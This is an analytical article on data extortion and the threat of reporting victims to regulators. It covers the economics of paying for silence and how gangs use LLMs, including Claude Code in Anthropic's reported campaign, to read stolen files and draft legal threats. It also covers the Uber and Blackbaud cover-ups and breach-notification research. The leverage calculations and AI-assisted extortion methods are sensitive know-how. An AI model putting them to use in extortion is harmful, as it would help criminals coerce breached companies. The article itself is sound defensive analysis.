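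A victim has a reason to pay for silence only if it believes that the attacker will report it if it refuses and stay quiet if it pays. Gangs are much better at proving that they will report. Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters has removed the reason to pay for silence, because a company whose regulator already knows about the breach has nothing left to hide from it. Ransomed made a similar mistake by naming its supposed victims on a public blog while offering to protect them from fines.

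Even with a fully credible threat, an attacker can extract only a limited amount, because the victim can report first. Suppose the firm in the worked example is so obscure that a leak-site post raises the regulator's chance of discovering the breach only from 30% to 35%. Refusing to pay and staying silent then costs an expected 35% of €2.5m, or €0.875m. That is €0.125m more than paying and hiding the breach, before counting the ransom.

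If the attacker is certain to report a firm that refuses to pay, staying silent costs the firm the full €2.5m. But the firm can avoid this by reporting the breach itself, which costs €1.0m. The threat therefore doubles the attacker's leverage, to €0.25m, and can't raise it further.

The threat also has to hold up if the victim consults a lawyer. MeridianLink's lawyers could establish within minutes that the SEC rule wasn't yet in force. A small business owner who found the MongoDB note might have had nobody to ask, and might well have believed the part about arrest. False legal claims probably work best on the victims with the least legal exposure.

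Regulators could weaken the threat by ignoring tips from criminals. Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb suggested to The Record that they might disregard reports without trustworthy evidence, so that false complaints don't overwhelm them. This would deal with cases like Ransomed's, where the attacks may never have happened. It wouldn't stop a gang that attaches the stolen files to its report, and a regulator that ignored a true report would leave the people affected without a warning.

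### How far to trust the record

Published accounts are fairly reliable about what attackers wrote, because researchers and journalists could read the notes and leak sites directly, but they are much less reliable about what happened next.

| Case | Sum demanded | Did the attacker report the victim? | Did a regulator act? | Did the victim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunCrypt and Grief notes | Varied by victim | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
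| MongoDB databases, 2020 | 0.015 bitcoin, about $137 | No known report | No known action | Unknown |
| Ransomed, 2023 | €50,000 to €200,000 | No known report | No known action | Unknown; the gang listed payments as "pending" |
| ALPHV and MeridianLink, 2023 | Undisclosed | Yes, according to the gang | No known action; the SEC declined to comment | Unknown |
| Qilin's legal service, 2025 | Varied by victim | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
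| Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, 2026 | Undisclosed | Yes, according to Krebs on Security | Unknown | Some reportedly did |

The public cases lean towards threats that failed or that the attacker never meant to keep private, because a company that paid for silence and got it has good reason to say nothing. The tactic may therefore work more often than the table shows. In 2024, Sophos said it was unclear how well the tactic works, noted that gangs don't always carry out the threat, and knew of no convictions that had followed from an attacker's referral.

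Security firms also have a commercial interest in making the danger look large, and they make mistakes. Akamai names WereWolves among four gangs that explicitly threatened victims with regulators, but its table lists no specific threat by WereWolves, only laws the gang would be "likely to threaten". It also lists the European Data Protection Board as a body that gangs threaten to send reports to, although the board coordinates national regulators and doesn't handle complaints about individual companies. Sophos attributes the child abuse post to Monti in one passage and to WereWolves in another.

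The MeridianLink case has the best support, because the company confirmed that it was attacked. But the evidence that ALPHV filed anything with the SEC comes from ALPHV's own screenshots.

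## What AI adds to the threat

The MongoDB attacker threatened to report its victims to a law rather than a regulator, and ALPHV accused MeridianLink of breaking a rule that companies didn't yet have to follow. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text, would probably have caught both mistakes in seconds. An LLM can also help extortionists understand the files they have stolen, which most gangs knew very little about until recently.

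### More files than anyone could read

*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the extortion group FulcrumSec claimed in June to have taken 700,717 files, totaling 1.3 terabytes, from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. At one minute per file, one person would need about 11,700 hours to read them, nearly six years of full-time work. Finishing within a 72-hour ransom deadline would take more than 160 people reading around the clock.

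Gangs therefore rarely tried. Jamie MacColl studies ransomware at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. In The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, he explains that most groups attack many organisations and accept that only a fraction will pay, rather than getting the most out of each set of data. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), gangs commonly base the ransom on what commercial databases list about the victim's business.

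A gang had to read the stolen files to make a precise legal threat. Which laws apply depends on whose records are in the archive and where those people live, and the size of a fine depends partly on how many people are affected and how sensitive their records are. That is probably why Interlock's form letter listed six laws but no sum. A forum advertisement that Sophos found suggests that a few criminals looked for help, but a person could read only a small part of a large archive.

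*ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"; Самусенко, 2026) quotes Irina Mezheneva, an engineer at the Russian security company Gazinformservice, on why this has changed. Nobody can sort terabytes by hand, she says, but tools that classify documents automatically are now cheap and easy to get. In her view, extortionists have adopted these tools just as every organisation with a large archive is doing.

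### Reading, matching and writing

An LLM can do three jobs for an extortionist, and they differ in cost and in how much they depend on the stolen files.

Reading means going through the files to find what matters, such as patient records, contracts or an audit warning about weak passwords. It takes the most computing power because the model has to process the archive itself.

Matching means connecting those findings to laws and to a possible fine. The maximum fine is easy to work out, because the GDPR has only two ceilings and the victim's accounts show its turnover. Estimating what a regulator would impose is much harder, since that depends on the type of data, the victim's cooperation and the regulator's past decisions. A gang has little reason to try, because a realistic estimate would nearly always be lower than the maximum.

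AI can write something that resembles a lawyer's memo, in the victim's own language, at almost no cost and without any stolen files. Snape (2026), in *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, points out that a gang could base such a document on what that kind of company would ordinarily hold. Anyone can guess that a hospital has medical records, so a detailed legal memo doesn't prove that the gang has read any files.

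### Five cases

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes one operator who ran a data extortion campaign with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models carry out tasks on a computer. Within a month the campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator encrypted nothing and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more, to keep the data private.

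Claude Code organised the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to set the ransom, and wrote notes containing exact financial figures, employee counts and threats based on the rules of each victim's industry. Anthropic published simulated examples of this output rather than the originals. One is a ransom note to a defence contractor. It names export-control agencies, tax authorities and safety bodies as recipients of the files, warns of "regulatory penalties in millions" and presents the six-figure demand as a fraction of the likely losses. Another is a "profit plan" targeting an organisation with donors, which lists a threat to report the victim to regulators alongside threats to reveal salaries and sell donor records.

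Anthropic runs the model, so its account of what Claude did is first-hand. Anthropic could not see how the victims made their decisions, and it doesn't mention whether any of them paid. The simulated ransom notes may also be tidier than the real ones.

GuidePoint's analysts watched FulcrumSec explain to a victim during a negotiation, step by step, how it had linked customers' identities across a very complex set of databases. In GuidePoint's re-creation of the message, the group describes how one shared key connects a customer's name to bank details, identity documents and credit scores, and how it recovered personal identifiers that the company had disguised. The group then remarks that the company had protected its passwords properly, so the company knew how to do better.

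GuidePoint Security infers that an LLM did the analysis, because FulcrumSec had little time and had never shown that much skill. The inference is sensible and fits the group's own boasts. FulcrumSec claimed to have summarised files from the technology company Avnet with ChatGPT, using an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet. It also told the news site DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had analysed the private drug-discovery models of Novo Nordisk, from which it initially demanded $25 million.

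The re-created message doesn't cite any law, but it would help a regulator show that the company's security fell short of the GDPR's Article 32. It also removes a possible excuse for not telling the people affected, since the GDPR doesn't require a company to tell them if the thief can't read the data. Uren suspects that FulcrumSec was trying to interest class-action lawyers, rather than regulators, when it called Novo Nordisk's security "absolutely catastrophic".

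DragonForce, a gang that rents its ransomware to affiliates, tells victims that it has legal counsel on staff. GuidePoint has seen the claim in negotiations and in advertisements for affiliates. It considers the claim almost certainly false and concludes that the "lawyer" is an LLM. The evidence of AI use is thinner here than for FulcrumSec. GuidePoint argues mainly that it would be absurd for a gang to employ experts in international data law, and it doesn't publish any of the supposed lawyer's work. DragonForce could also be bluffing without AI, or have someone with a little legal training.

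TITAN, which appeared in April 2026, advertises all three jobs as a package. According to Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026), TITAN claims that its engine sorts documents by sensitivity, finds undeclared revenue and false invoices, and assesses a victim's exposure under more than 50 privacy frameworks. Affiliates also get ready-made notices to data protection authorities, tax agencies, financial intelligence units (which handle reports of money laundering) and the media. The Russian security company Positive Technologies says TITAN also claims to calculate the largest ransom a victim can certainly pay.

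Nobody outside the gang has confirmed that the engine works, but the gang is real. WatchGuard's *TITAN*, a tracker entry, lists nine victims, and the security firm Cyberxtron counted 24 in ten countries. At the advertised speed, the engine would process the Novo Nordisk files in under two hours. Software that sorts files by type and keyword could plausibly do that, but an LLM reading every page would need far more hardware, so the claim may hold only for the sorting, not the legal analysis. TITAN also has reason to exaggerate, because it makes money by attracting affiliates, who keep 90% of each ransom.

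Another gang, The Gentlemen, discussed building its own models to find valuable stolen files, according to chats that leaked from a criminal hosting provider. The chats are better evidence of interest than an advertisement because the members were writing to each other, but they don't show that the gang built anything. Positive Technologies, which described the chats to Самусенко, sells software for classifying data and recommended it in the same article.

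The fifth case involves AI-written legal reports that lawyers at Kennedys have seen in their clients' cases. Arran Roberts, a partner, told Insurance Business that the firm had logged several in a single week. The report Alexandra O'Hare described gave worst-case fines, ignoring the type of data involved and every mitigating factor a regulator would normally weigh.

The lawyers saw the reports but not how the gangs made them. Roberts told Snape that nobody knows whether the gangs wrote them while inside the network, or whether they have the documents they describe. O'Hare says the tactic hasn't spread further because most small gangs can't afford to feed stolen data into a model at scale. That explains why small gangs don't read whole archives, but not why they don't produce a cheap template with the victim's name on it. They may already do so, since the evidence comes from two lawyers at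 one firm who may not have seen such cases.

In the table below, "observed" means someone outside the gang saw the AI do the job or saw the result, "inferred" means an outside expert concluded from indirect signs that the AI did it, and "claimed" means only the gang says it did.

| Case | Reading the files | Matching to laws and prices | Writing the argument | Have victims paid the gang? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
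| Claude Code operator, 2025 | Observed | Observed | Observed | Not reported |
| FulcrumSec | Inferred, and claimed by the gang | Ransom tied to the data; no law cited | Inferred | Sometimes |
| DragonForce | No evidence | Claimed | Inferred | Sometimes |
| TITAN | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Unknown |
| Reports seen by Kennedys | Unclear | Maximum fines observed; AI's part inferred | Reports observed; AI's part inferred | Not reported |

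The "sometimes" entries are based on Uren's statement that both gangs have a verifiable record of stealing data, negotiating and occasionally getting paid. The entries don't show that AI was the reason.

### Whether the threats raise payments

In GuidePoint Security's view, criminals use AI much as everyone else does, as a productivity tool that makes repetitive work cheaper, and it is gradually lowering the skill needed for extortion. In RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that new business strategies have changed ransomware more than new technology has, and that criminals seldom change a method that works. They expect gangs to adopt AI agents widely only if existing methods become much less profitable.

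Payments to some gangs have already fallen. GuidePoint tracked more than $42 million in payments to Akira in the first half of 2025 but only $8.7 million a year later. Lyne and MacColl were writing about autonomous hacking, which gangs have little need for while victims are plentiful. A legal report is much closer to the kind of innovation they say criminals do adopt, because it gives a gang a new way to pressure a victim it already has.

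Some criminals who used AI heavily have struggled to collect any money. Uren describes two hackers who were very good at breaking in but bad at getting paid. One broke into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks with the help of several LLMs, and the other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies. JADEPUFFER, malware that the security firm Sysdig described as an extortion operation run by an LLM from start to finish, encrypted victims' files without saving the keys, so paying could not have recovered them. The ransom note also gave a payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation. Lyne and MacColl dispute that JADEPUFFER was fully automated, since a human chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

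These failures are weak evidence about legal threats, since none of the three operations is known to have relied on them. They suggest that an LLM can't replace working payment arrangements or someone who checks the work. An established reputation may matter less. DragonForce, active since 2023, had one, but FulcrumSec was only about a month old when it claimed to be using ChatGPT on Avnet's files, and it still sometimes gets paid.

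No study has compared victims who received an AI-written legal threat with similar victims who didn't. General payment figures don't show whether these threats make victims more likely to pay, either. In Coveware's cases, the payment rate fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, just as Kennedys began to see the reports. For an earlier period, the law firm DLA Piper, summarising figures from the incident response company S-RM, reports a rise in the share of victims paying, from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. S-RM also thinks that LLMs have made established gangs' messages more polished and better at applying psychological pressure. But manufacturing had the highest payment rate in S-RM's figures, at 37%, and DLA Piper attributes that to interrupted production, not legal exposure.

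Data on what victims pay are no clearer. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the average payment rose 176% in one quarter, to about $1.9 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments explain the gap. Many came from law firms after the Silent Ransom group threatened to publish sensitive legal records, and those firms were probably more worried about their clients than about a regulator. But the insurer Cowbell told Insurance Journal (2026) that its average payments fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, and credited better negotiation and better-prepared customers.

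Qilin offers a rough before-and-after comparison because it launched its legal service in June 2025. GuidePoint, using data from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, identified 65 payments to Qilin in the first half of 2025 and 43 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the number of victims on Qilin's leak site rose from 326 to 659, so the payment rate fell from one for every five listed victims to one for every fifteen. The average payment rose from $413,000 to $463,000.

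If the legal service helped Qilin, it didn't help enough to offset the group's other problems. GuidePoint suggests that Qilin's attacks often did too little damage, since in GuidePoint's experience victims pay mainly when they have lost their backups and have no other way to recover. It also thinks that Qilin may have lost experienced affiliates to rivals. Nobody knows how many affiliates use the legal service, so the comparison can't rule out that it works for those who do.

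Legal threats may also be a response to victims' refusal to pay. *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links the growing pressure in negotiations to organisations' growing reluctance to pay. If gangs make legal threats mostly when a victim is already refusing, threatened victims will pay less often than others even if the threats work.

By Galinkin's figures, a cheap legal threat is profitable if it persuades one more victim in a hundred to pay, but an effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect. Detecting a rise in the payment rate from 19% to 20%, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 25,000 victims who received the threat and as many who didn't. Pogorelec reports 2,830 listed victims worldwide in a record quarter. Detecting a rise of ten percentage points would take fewer than 300 victims in each group, so the firms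 that negotiate for victims could test for a large effect if they pooled their cases and recorded which gangs made legal threats.

### Which leverage grows

AI mostly enlarges perceived leverage. In the worked example, a firm that expected an €8m fine and thought that paying would probably hide the breach would perceive €5.15m of leverage when only €0.25m existed. Creating that belief takes only the writing job, and the report that O'Hare described was an attempt to do so. Attackers can also try this on any company under the GDPR, since all of them face a statutory maximum fine, while few victims have evidence of a tax crime in their files.

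An AI model that reads all the stolen files can give a gang real leverage when the victim has committed an offence. Suppose that one victim in 50 is hiding something similar to the tax evasion in the worked example, which gave the attacker €1.5m of leverage. A gang that samples files by hand might find the evidence 10% of the time, while a gang whose model reads every file might find it 90% of the time. The average leverage per victim would rise from €3,000 to €27,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a gang would want an engine like TITAN's even if it usually found nothing. Evidence of a real offence is also harder for a victim's lawyer to dismiss than an exaggerated fine, because checking a false invoice will only confirm the gang's claim.

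Reading the stolen files can also turn up evidence that increases the fine for the breach. The worked example assumed that the regulator would learn the same facts whether or not the firm paid. Suppose instead that the files include an audit that warned the directors about the weakness two years earlier, and that the fine is €1.0m without the audit and €1.5m with it. The firm expects a fine of €1.1m if the regulator has a 20% chance of finding the audit by itself, and €1.5m if the gang sends it in. The gang then has €0.4m of leverage over a firm that reported the breach on time.

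That 20% is not too low, given how few reported incidents the UK regulator formally investigates. The firm can remove this leverage by disclosing the audit to the regulator, but it then has to accept the larger fine, perhaps with some reduction for cooperating.

AI probably also strengthens the threat to publish. Companies have long argued that stolen data is usually too messy for criminals to exploit, and lawyers at Kennedys think AI weakens that argument. A gang that joins scattered tables into complete profiles of named customers, as FulcrumSec said it could, can do those customers more harm by publishing the data, which could mean a larger fine and more lawsuits for the company.

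AI adds less to the threat that attackers will report the breach to regulators themselves. Using AI to draft the complaint saves the gang some effort, but filing one was already easy, and the victim can still report first.

### Using AI to check the gang's figures

A victim can use the same tools with better information than the gang has, including the original files, access logs, contracts and knowledge of which safeguards were in place. An LLM could compare the gang's account with the logs, estimate how many people's records the named folders contain, and check whether each law cited in the gang's report applies to the company. It could also look up what regulators have imposed in similar cases. The gang skips this step, which is the hard part of matching a breach to a penalty. Lawyers would have an analysis within hours, though they would still have to verify it.

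The details a gang includes in its report to frighten the victim can also help the victim respond. O'Hare told Snape that references to particular folders show forensic investigators where to look and give the company a head start on preparing notifications. Ray Umerley, Coveware's chief information security officer, recommends in Veeam's report that executives ask what they have verified, what the attacker is claiming, what they are assuming for now and what would change their decision. An AI-written legal report counts as something the attacker is claiming until someone has checked it.

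A company can respond faster if it recorded where it keeps personal data before the attack. Otherwise, it has to search for the data while the ransom deadline runs, and after an encryption attack it may not be able to open the files. Uploading a suspect folder to a public chatbot could disclose the same personal data again. A model's mistake can also lead a company to believe that a real breach is too minor to report.

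A correct estimate of the penalty may not calm the board. Coveware finds that first-time victims tend to be strongly averse to losses, and a board that has seen €20m in writing may find it hard to think in terms of €1m. A board that has already decided to report the breach can leave the estimate to its lawyers.

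## Whether paying keeps a breach from the regulator

An extortionist who sells silence is making a short argument:

1. If the regulator learns of the breach, it will fine you.
2. If you pay us, the regulator won't learn of it.
3. The ransom is smaller than the fine, so paying is cheaper.

The conclusion also holds only if a failed attempt to hide the breach costs nothing extra, which the gang doesn't mention. And the gang presents both the fine and the silence as certain, though either might not happen.

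The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), formally investigated only about one in 76 of the cyber incidents reported to it in the third quarter of 2026. The ICO presumably picks the worst cases, so a company that ignored its auditors' warnings is more likely to be investigated. But a typical British victim that reports a breach will probably never face a formal investigation, let alone a fine.

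### What the law expects of a victim that has paid

The duty to notify arises from the breach itself, whether or not anyone has published the data. Paying doesn't undo the breach, because the thief has already had the files.

The GDPR excuses a victim from telling the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the ICO's guidance, paying a gang does not by itself meet this test, even though gangs usually promise to delete the files in return. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ransomware* (2022) explains that an organisation that pays must still treat the data as compromised and consider how to protect the people affected. That seems right, since the only evidence of deletion comes from the thief.

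Paying doesn't earn a smaller fine either. In July 2022 the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, wrote to the professional bodies for solicitors and barristers. They had heard that "a belief persists" that paying might protect the data or lower the penalty (Legal Futures, *Stop advising clients to pay cyber-ransoms, lawyers told*). Some firms thought paying meant they didn't need to deal with the regulator at all, which the ICO (2022) called incorrect. The letter says that paying criminals doesn't lower the risk to individuals and "will not reduce any penalties incurred through ICO enforcement action". The ICO does give credit to a victim that works out what happened, learns from it, reports it where appropriate and can show that it followed NCSC guidance.

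Slaughter and May's *Has the ICO just told lawyers not to advise clients to pay* disagrees with readers who took the letter as an instruction to lawyers never to recommend paying. A victim with locked systems and no backups may have reasons to pay that are unrelated to fines.

The no-credit rule has two limits. The size of a fine also depends on how much harm people suffer, so a payment that kept the files off the internet could still lower the fine indirectly. The rule also binds only the British regulator. Regulators elsewhere in Europe must weigh what a company did to limit the harm, and a company could argue that paying a ransom counts, though it would have to persuade them that the criminal's promise had protected people.

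### How many victims stay silent

The gang's claim that the regulator may never find out is better supported. The best figure comes from the FBI, which secretly had access to the systems of the ransomware group Hive for about seven months before shutting it down in January 2023. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

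Some of the 80% that did not report to the police may have notified a privacy authority, and others may have had no duty to. But a firm that hid an attack from the police was probably reluctant to tell anyone else.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, studied ransomware incidents between May 2021 and June 2022. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, it couldn't tell whether the company had paid in 94.2% of them. Attackers had published data in 37.88%, so ENISA concluded that the other 62.12% of companies had either come to an agreement with the attackers or "found another solution".

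That conclusion goes a little further than the data. A gang may not bother to publish a dull set of files, and a victim may restore from backups instead of paying, so the 62% is at most a loose upper limit on how many paid. It doesn't show how many told a regulator, and ENISA could count only the incidents it had heard about, so the best-hidden ones are missing.

### How hidden breaches come to light

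Either the victim's side or the criminals can expose a secret breach, and the victim can't control the criminals. Some gangs, such as Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, report breaches to regulators themselves. Others lose control of their records, as The Gentlemen did when its chats leaked. Police also arrest hackers and seize servers. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had paid.

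A privacy regulator may still not hear about a particular breach. The FBI treated the organizations Hive attacked as victims and gave them keys to unlock their files, and there is no sign that it passed their names to regulators. But a company that has paid to keep a breach secret can't know whether a police force somewhere already has its name.

The breach stays secret only if everyone at the company who worked on the response keeps quiet. Employees fall out with their managers, and in the US they can apply for the SEC's whistleblower rewards. New managers, buyers and auditors review old decisions and have no stake in protecting them.

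A breach is much harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance per year of giving it away. The chance that the secret gets out within three years is then about 17% if three people know, 45% if ten know, and 95% if fifty know. In the worked example, hiding the breach stopped being worthwhile at a 40% chance of exposure.

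### Uber paid for silence and got a year

In 2014 a hacker found a login key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, started to investigate Uber's security. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and in November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath.

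Ten days later, Sullivan learned that hackers had breached Uber again. They had got into its private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and copied data on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*.

*United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what Uber did next. Uber's staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign non-disclosure agreements. The staff disguised the payment as a bug bounty, a reward companies give outside researchers for reporting security flaws. The agreements falsely stated that the hackers hadn't taken any data. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms, but Uber worked out who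 they were and had them sign again under their real names. Sullivan then signed off on statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

Uber had a better chance of keeping its breach secret than most victims who pay, because it knew the hackers' real names and had their signatures, while most victims deal with an anonymous gang abroad. The breach still came out, and it was Uber that disclosed it, not the hackers. In autumn 2017 Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Sullivan falsely told him that nobody had downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public that November.

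The penalties followed from several directions:

- Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 US states and the District of Columbia, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018).
- The FTC withdrew a settlement that it had already accepted and replaced it with a stricter one. Uber had to run a privacy programme for 20 years.
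- The Dutch regulator fined Uber €600,000 for failing to report within 72 hours, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.
- The ICO fined Uber too, although British law at the time contained no duty to report. Fortune (2018) quotes its director of investigations, who said that paying the attackers and keeping quiet was not "an appropriate response".

Uber's $148 million settlement with the states was 1,480 times the ransom. Most of it was probably a penalty for hiding the breach, since the states sued over the failure to report promptly and the FTC had been ready to settle over the 2014 breach. Nobody knows what Uber would have paid if it had reported the breach honestly in 2016, and its security would have looked bad anyway because it had made the same mistake twice.

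Uber itself was not prosecuted. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* (July 2022) credits the new management with investigating quickly and telling the public and regulators about the breach. A company that has hidden a breach can therefore still benefit from disclosing it.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Orrick later refused Sullivan's request to end the probation early, citing the need to deter others and an "already lenient" sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Convicted Uber Security Chief Denied Early Probation Release* (2024).

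On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement tied to the payment had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that a company can't make a crime legal by approving it later. Sullivan also argued that the trial judge should have told jurors they could convict him of withholding information only if he personally had a duty to disclose it. Uber admitted that it had a duty to tell the FTC. The court didn't decide whether the judge had made a mistake, because it saw no realistic way for jurors to find that Sullivan had withheld information about the breach without also finding that he had caused Uber to break that duty.

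Sullivan's third complaint was that the judge should have required an explicit link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The court rejected it because of one of its own earlier rulings. It affirmed the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), about a month after Sullivan's probation was due to end.

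The obstruction charge required an open federal investigation, which very few extortion victims face. Misprision has no such requirement, so an executive at any American company who pays hackers and disguises the theft could in principle be charged with it. That risk now gives executives who might hide a breach to protect their jobs a personal reason not to.

Arrests could have exposed the breach even if Khosrowshahi had kept quiet, because criminals who cooperate with prosecutors have a strong reason to talk about the people who paid them. Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019, and one, Vasile Mereacre, confirmed at Sullivan's trial that they had downloaded the data (testimony summarised by the law firm Sidley, 2022).

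The Uber case shows what can happen to a company caught hiding a breach, but it is poor evidence of how often companies are caught, because those that hide a breach successfully never become case studies.

### Paying without hiding

Paying went wrong for Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities, schools and hospitals, even though it eventually told people about the breach. A hacker broke in early in 2020 and went undetected for three months. Blackbaud paid 24 bitcoin, then worth about $250,000, after the hacker threatened to expose the data. The FTC says in its complaint that Blackbaud never verified that the hacker had deleted anything.

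Blackbaud waited nearly two months to tell its customers, then said they didn't need to do anything. On 16 July 2020 it announced that the attackers hadn't reached donors' bank details or Social Security numbers. The Record reports that Blackbaud's IT staff realised within days that this was wrong but didn't tell senior management. Customers waited about two more months for the full account.

Blackbaud's customers, more than 13,000 organisations, had to warn their own donors, patients and pupils. Blackbaud's reassurance led some customers to think they had nothing to report, so some of the people affected were warned late and others never were, according to the Maine Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Aaron M. Frey Announces $49.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Blackbaud*.

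Blackbaud paid $49.5 million to the states and $3 million to the SEC, in total 210 times the ransom. The states also accused Blackbaud of weak security, so an honest early notice would have reduced these payments but not eliminated them. There is no sign that regulators treated Blackbaud more leniently because it paid the ransom.

PowerSchool, whose software American and Canadian schools use to manage student records, told its customers about a December 2024 data theft and also paid the attackers. Its chief executive, Gulati (2025), wrote to customers in May 2025 that the attackers had given "assurances and evidence" that they had deleted the data. By then someone was using the same data to extort individual school districts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that North Carolina's education department said PowerSchool's assurance had "proven to be incorrect". The Texas Attorney General's Office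 has sued the company over the records of more than 880,000 children and teachers in the state.

Nobody can say how often stolen data resurfaces after payment, because a copy can circulate without the victim noticing. The closest figure comes from a survey by the security company Proofpoint, cited by Mishcon de Reya, in which 37% of organisations that had paid a ransom later faced a second demand. Some of those demands may have concerned locked systems rather than stolen files, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers break promises to delete data. Still, a victim shouldn't assume that one payment will end the demands.

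Mishcon de Reya adds that smaller and short-lived gangs have less reputation to protect, and more of the ransom money now goes to them. Allison Nixon, who tracks Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, told Krebs on Security that the group promises to delete stolen data but offers no technical proof, and that the circle it comes from is prone to feuds and betrayals.

A second demand is particularly dangerous for a victim that paid the first one to hide the breach, because any report would by then be late. In the worked example, a late report triples the gang's leverage.

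### Which victims could hide a breach

Whether a breach stays hidden depends mostly on who else has to know. A supplier like Blackbaud or PowerSchool has almost no chance of hiding one, because it has to tell its customers in order to protect them, and the news is very likely to get out once thousands of customers know. A listed company would have to hide the breach from its auditors and investors and keep it out of its public filings, and a bank would have to hide it from supervisors who examine it regularly. For these organisations, the chance of hiding a large breach for several years is probably well below half. Uber, which had an unusual hold over the hackers, hid its breach for about a year.

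If a small private company pays, the chance that the regulator never finds out is probably better than even, and may be much better, although nobody has measured it. Only three or four people may know about the breach, no supervisory authority inspects the company, and a gang that is paid usually keeps the victim off its leak site. Hive's figures suggest that many such victims say nothing.

Yet small companies also have the least to fear from reporting. Suppose that one faces a 2% chance of a €50,000 fine if it reports a breach, an expected cost of €1,000. If it hides the breach, it faces a 5% chance of being caught and fined €100,000, an expected cost of €5,000. Hiding would break even only if the regulator fined just one in five of the companies it caught, which is possible if the regulator is overstretched and the company is a sympathetic victim.

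The gang's argument works best against a privately owned company between these extremes, where only a few people know about the breach and the security was careless enough that a regulator would probably impose a heavy fine. A mid-sized firm that stored health records without a password, and has an audit report proving it knew, could reasonably conclude that paying for silence is cheaper than reporting the breach, though a second demand could change that.

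## What breach notification laws have achieved

When a victim pays for silence, the people whose data was stolen get no warning. How much this harms them depends on how much warnings help, which researchers have been trying to measure for almost two decades. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and the other 49 US states had passed their own by 2018.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, describes two aims of these laws. One is to let people who receive a notice protect themselves, for instance by cancelling a card or freezing their credit file so that nobody else can open an account in their name. The other is to encourage companies to spend more on security so that they can avoid sending notices. Joe Simitian, who helped introduce the Californian law, gave both reasons for it.

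The second aim works only if publicity hurts the company, managers expect that harm, and the money they then spend stops attacks. Critics doubted both aims early on. The law professor Fred Cate argued that notices merely shift the burden of harmful breaches onto someone else and are an unnecessary cost when breaches do no harm.

### Comparing states before and after a law

Because states adopted breach notification laws in different years, researchers can compare those that had just adopted one with those that hadn't. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* illustrates this with Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which waited until 2017. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its reports would have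 risen by 4.5 instead of falling by 3.5, so the law's estimated effect is eight fewer reports per 100,000 people.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Real studies pool data from every state over many years, and they control for lasting differences between states and changes that affect the whole country at once. The method still assumes that the states would have followed parallel trends without the law. That assumption would fail if, for example, states passed laws in response to a surge in identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues checked and found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner.

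The method also assumes that one state's law has no effect in other states. This is doubtful, because the duty to notify depends on where the affected people live. An Oregon shop that loses the records of Californian customers has to notify them under Californian law. A national company may well apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, so people in states without a law get some of the benefit. The comparison then makes the law look less effective than it is.

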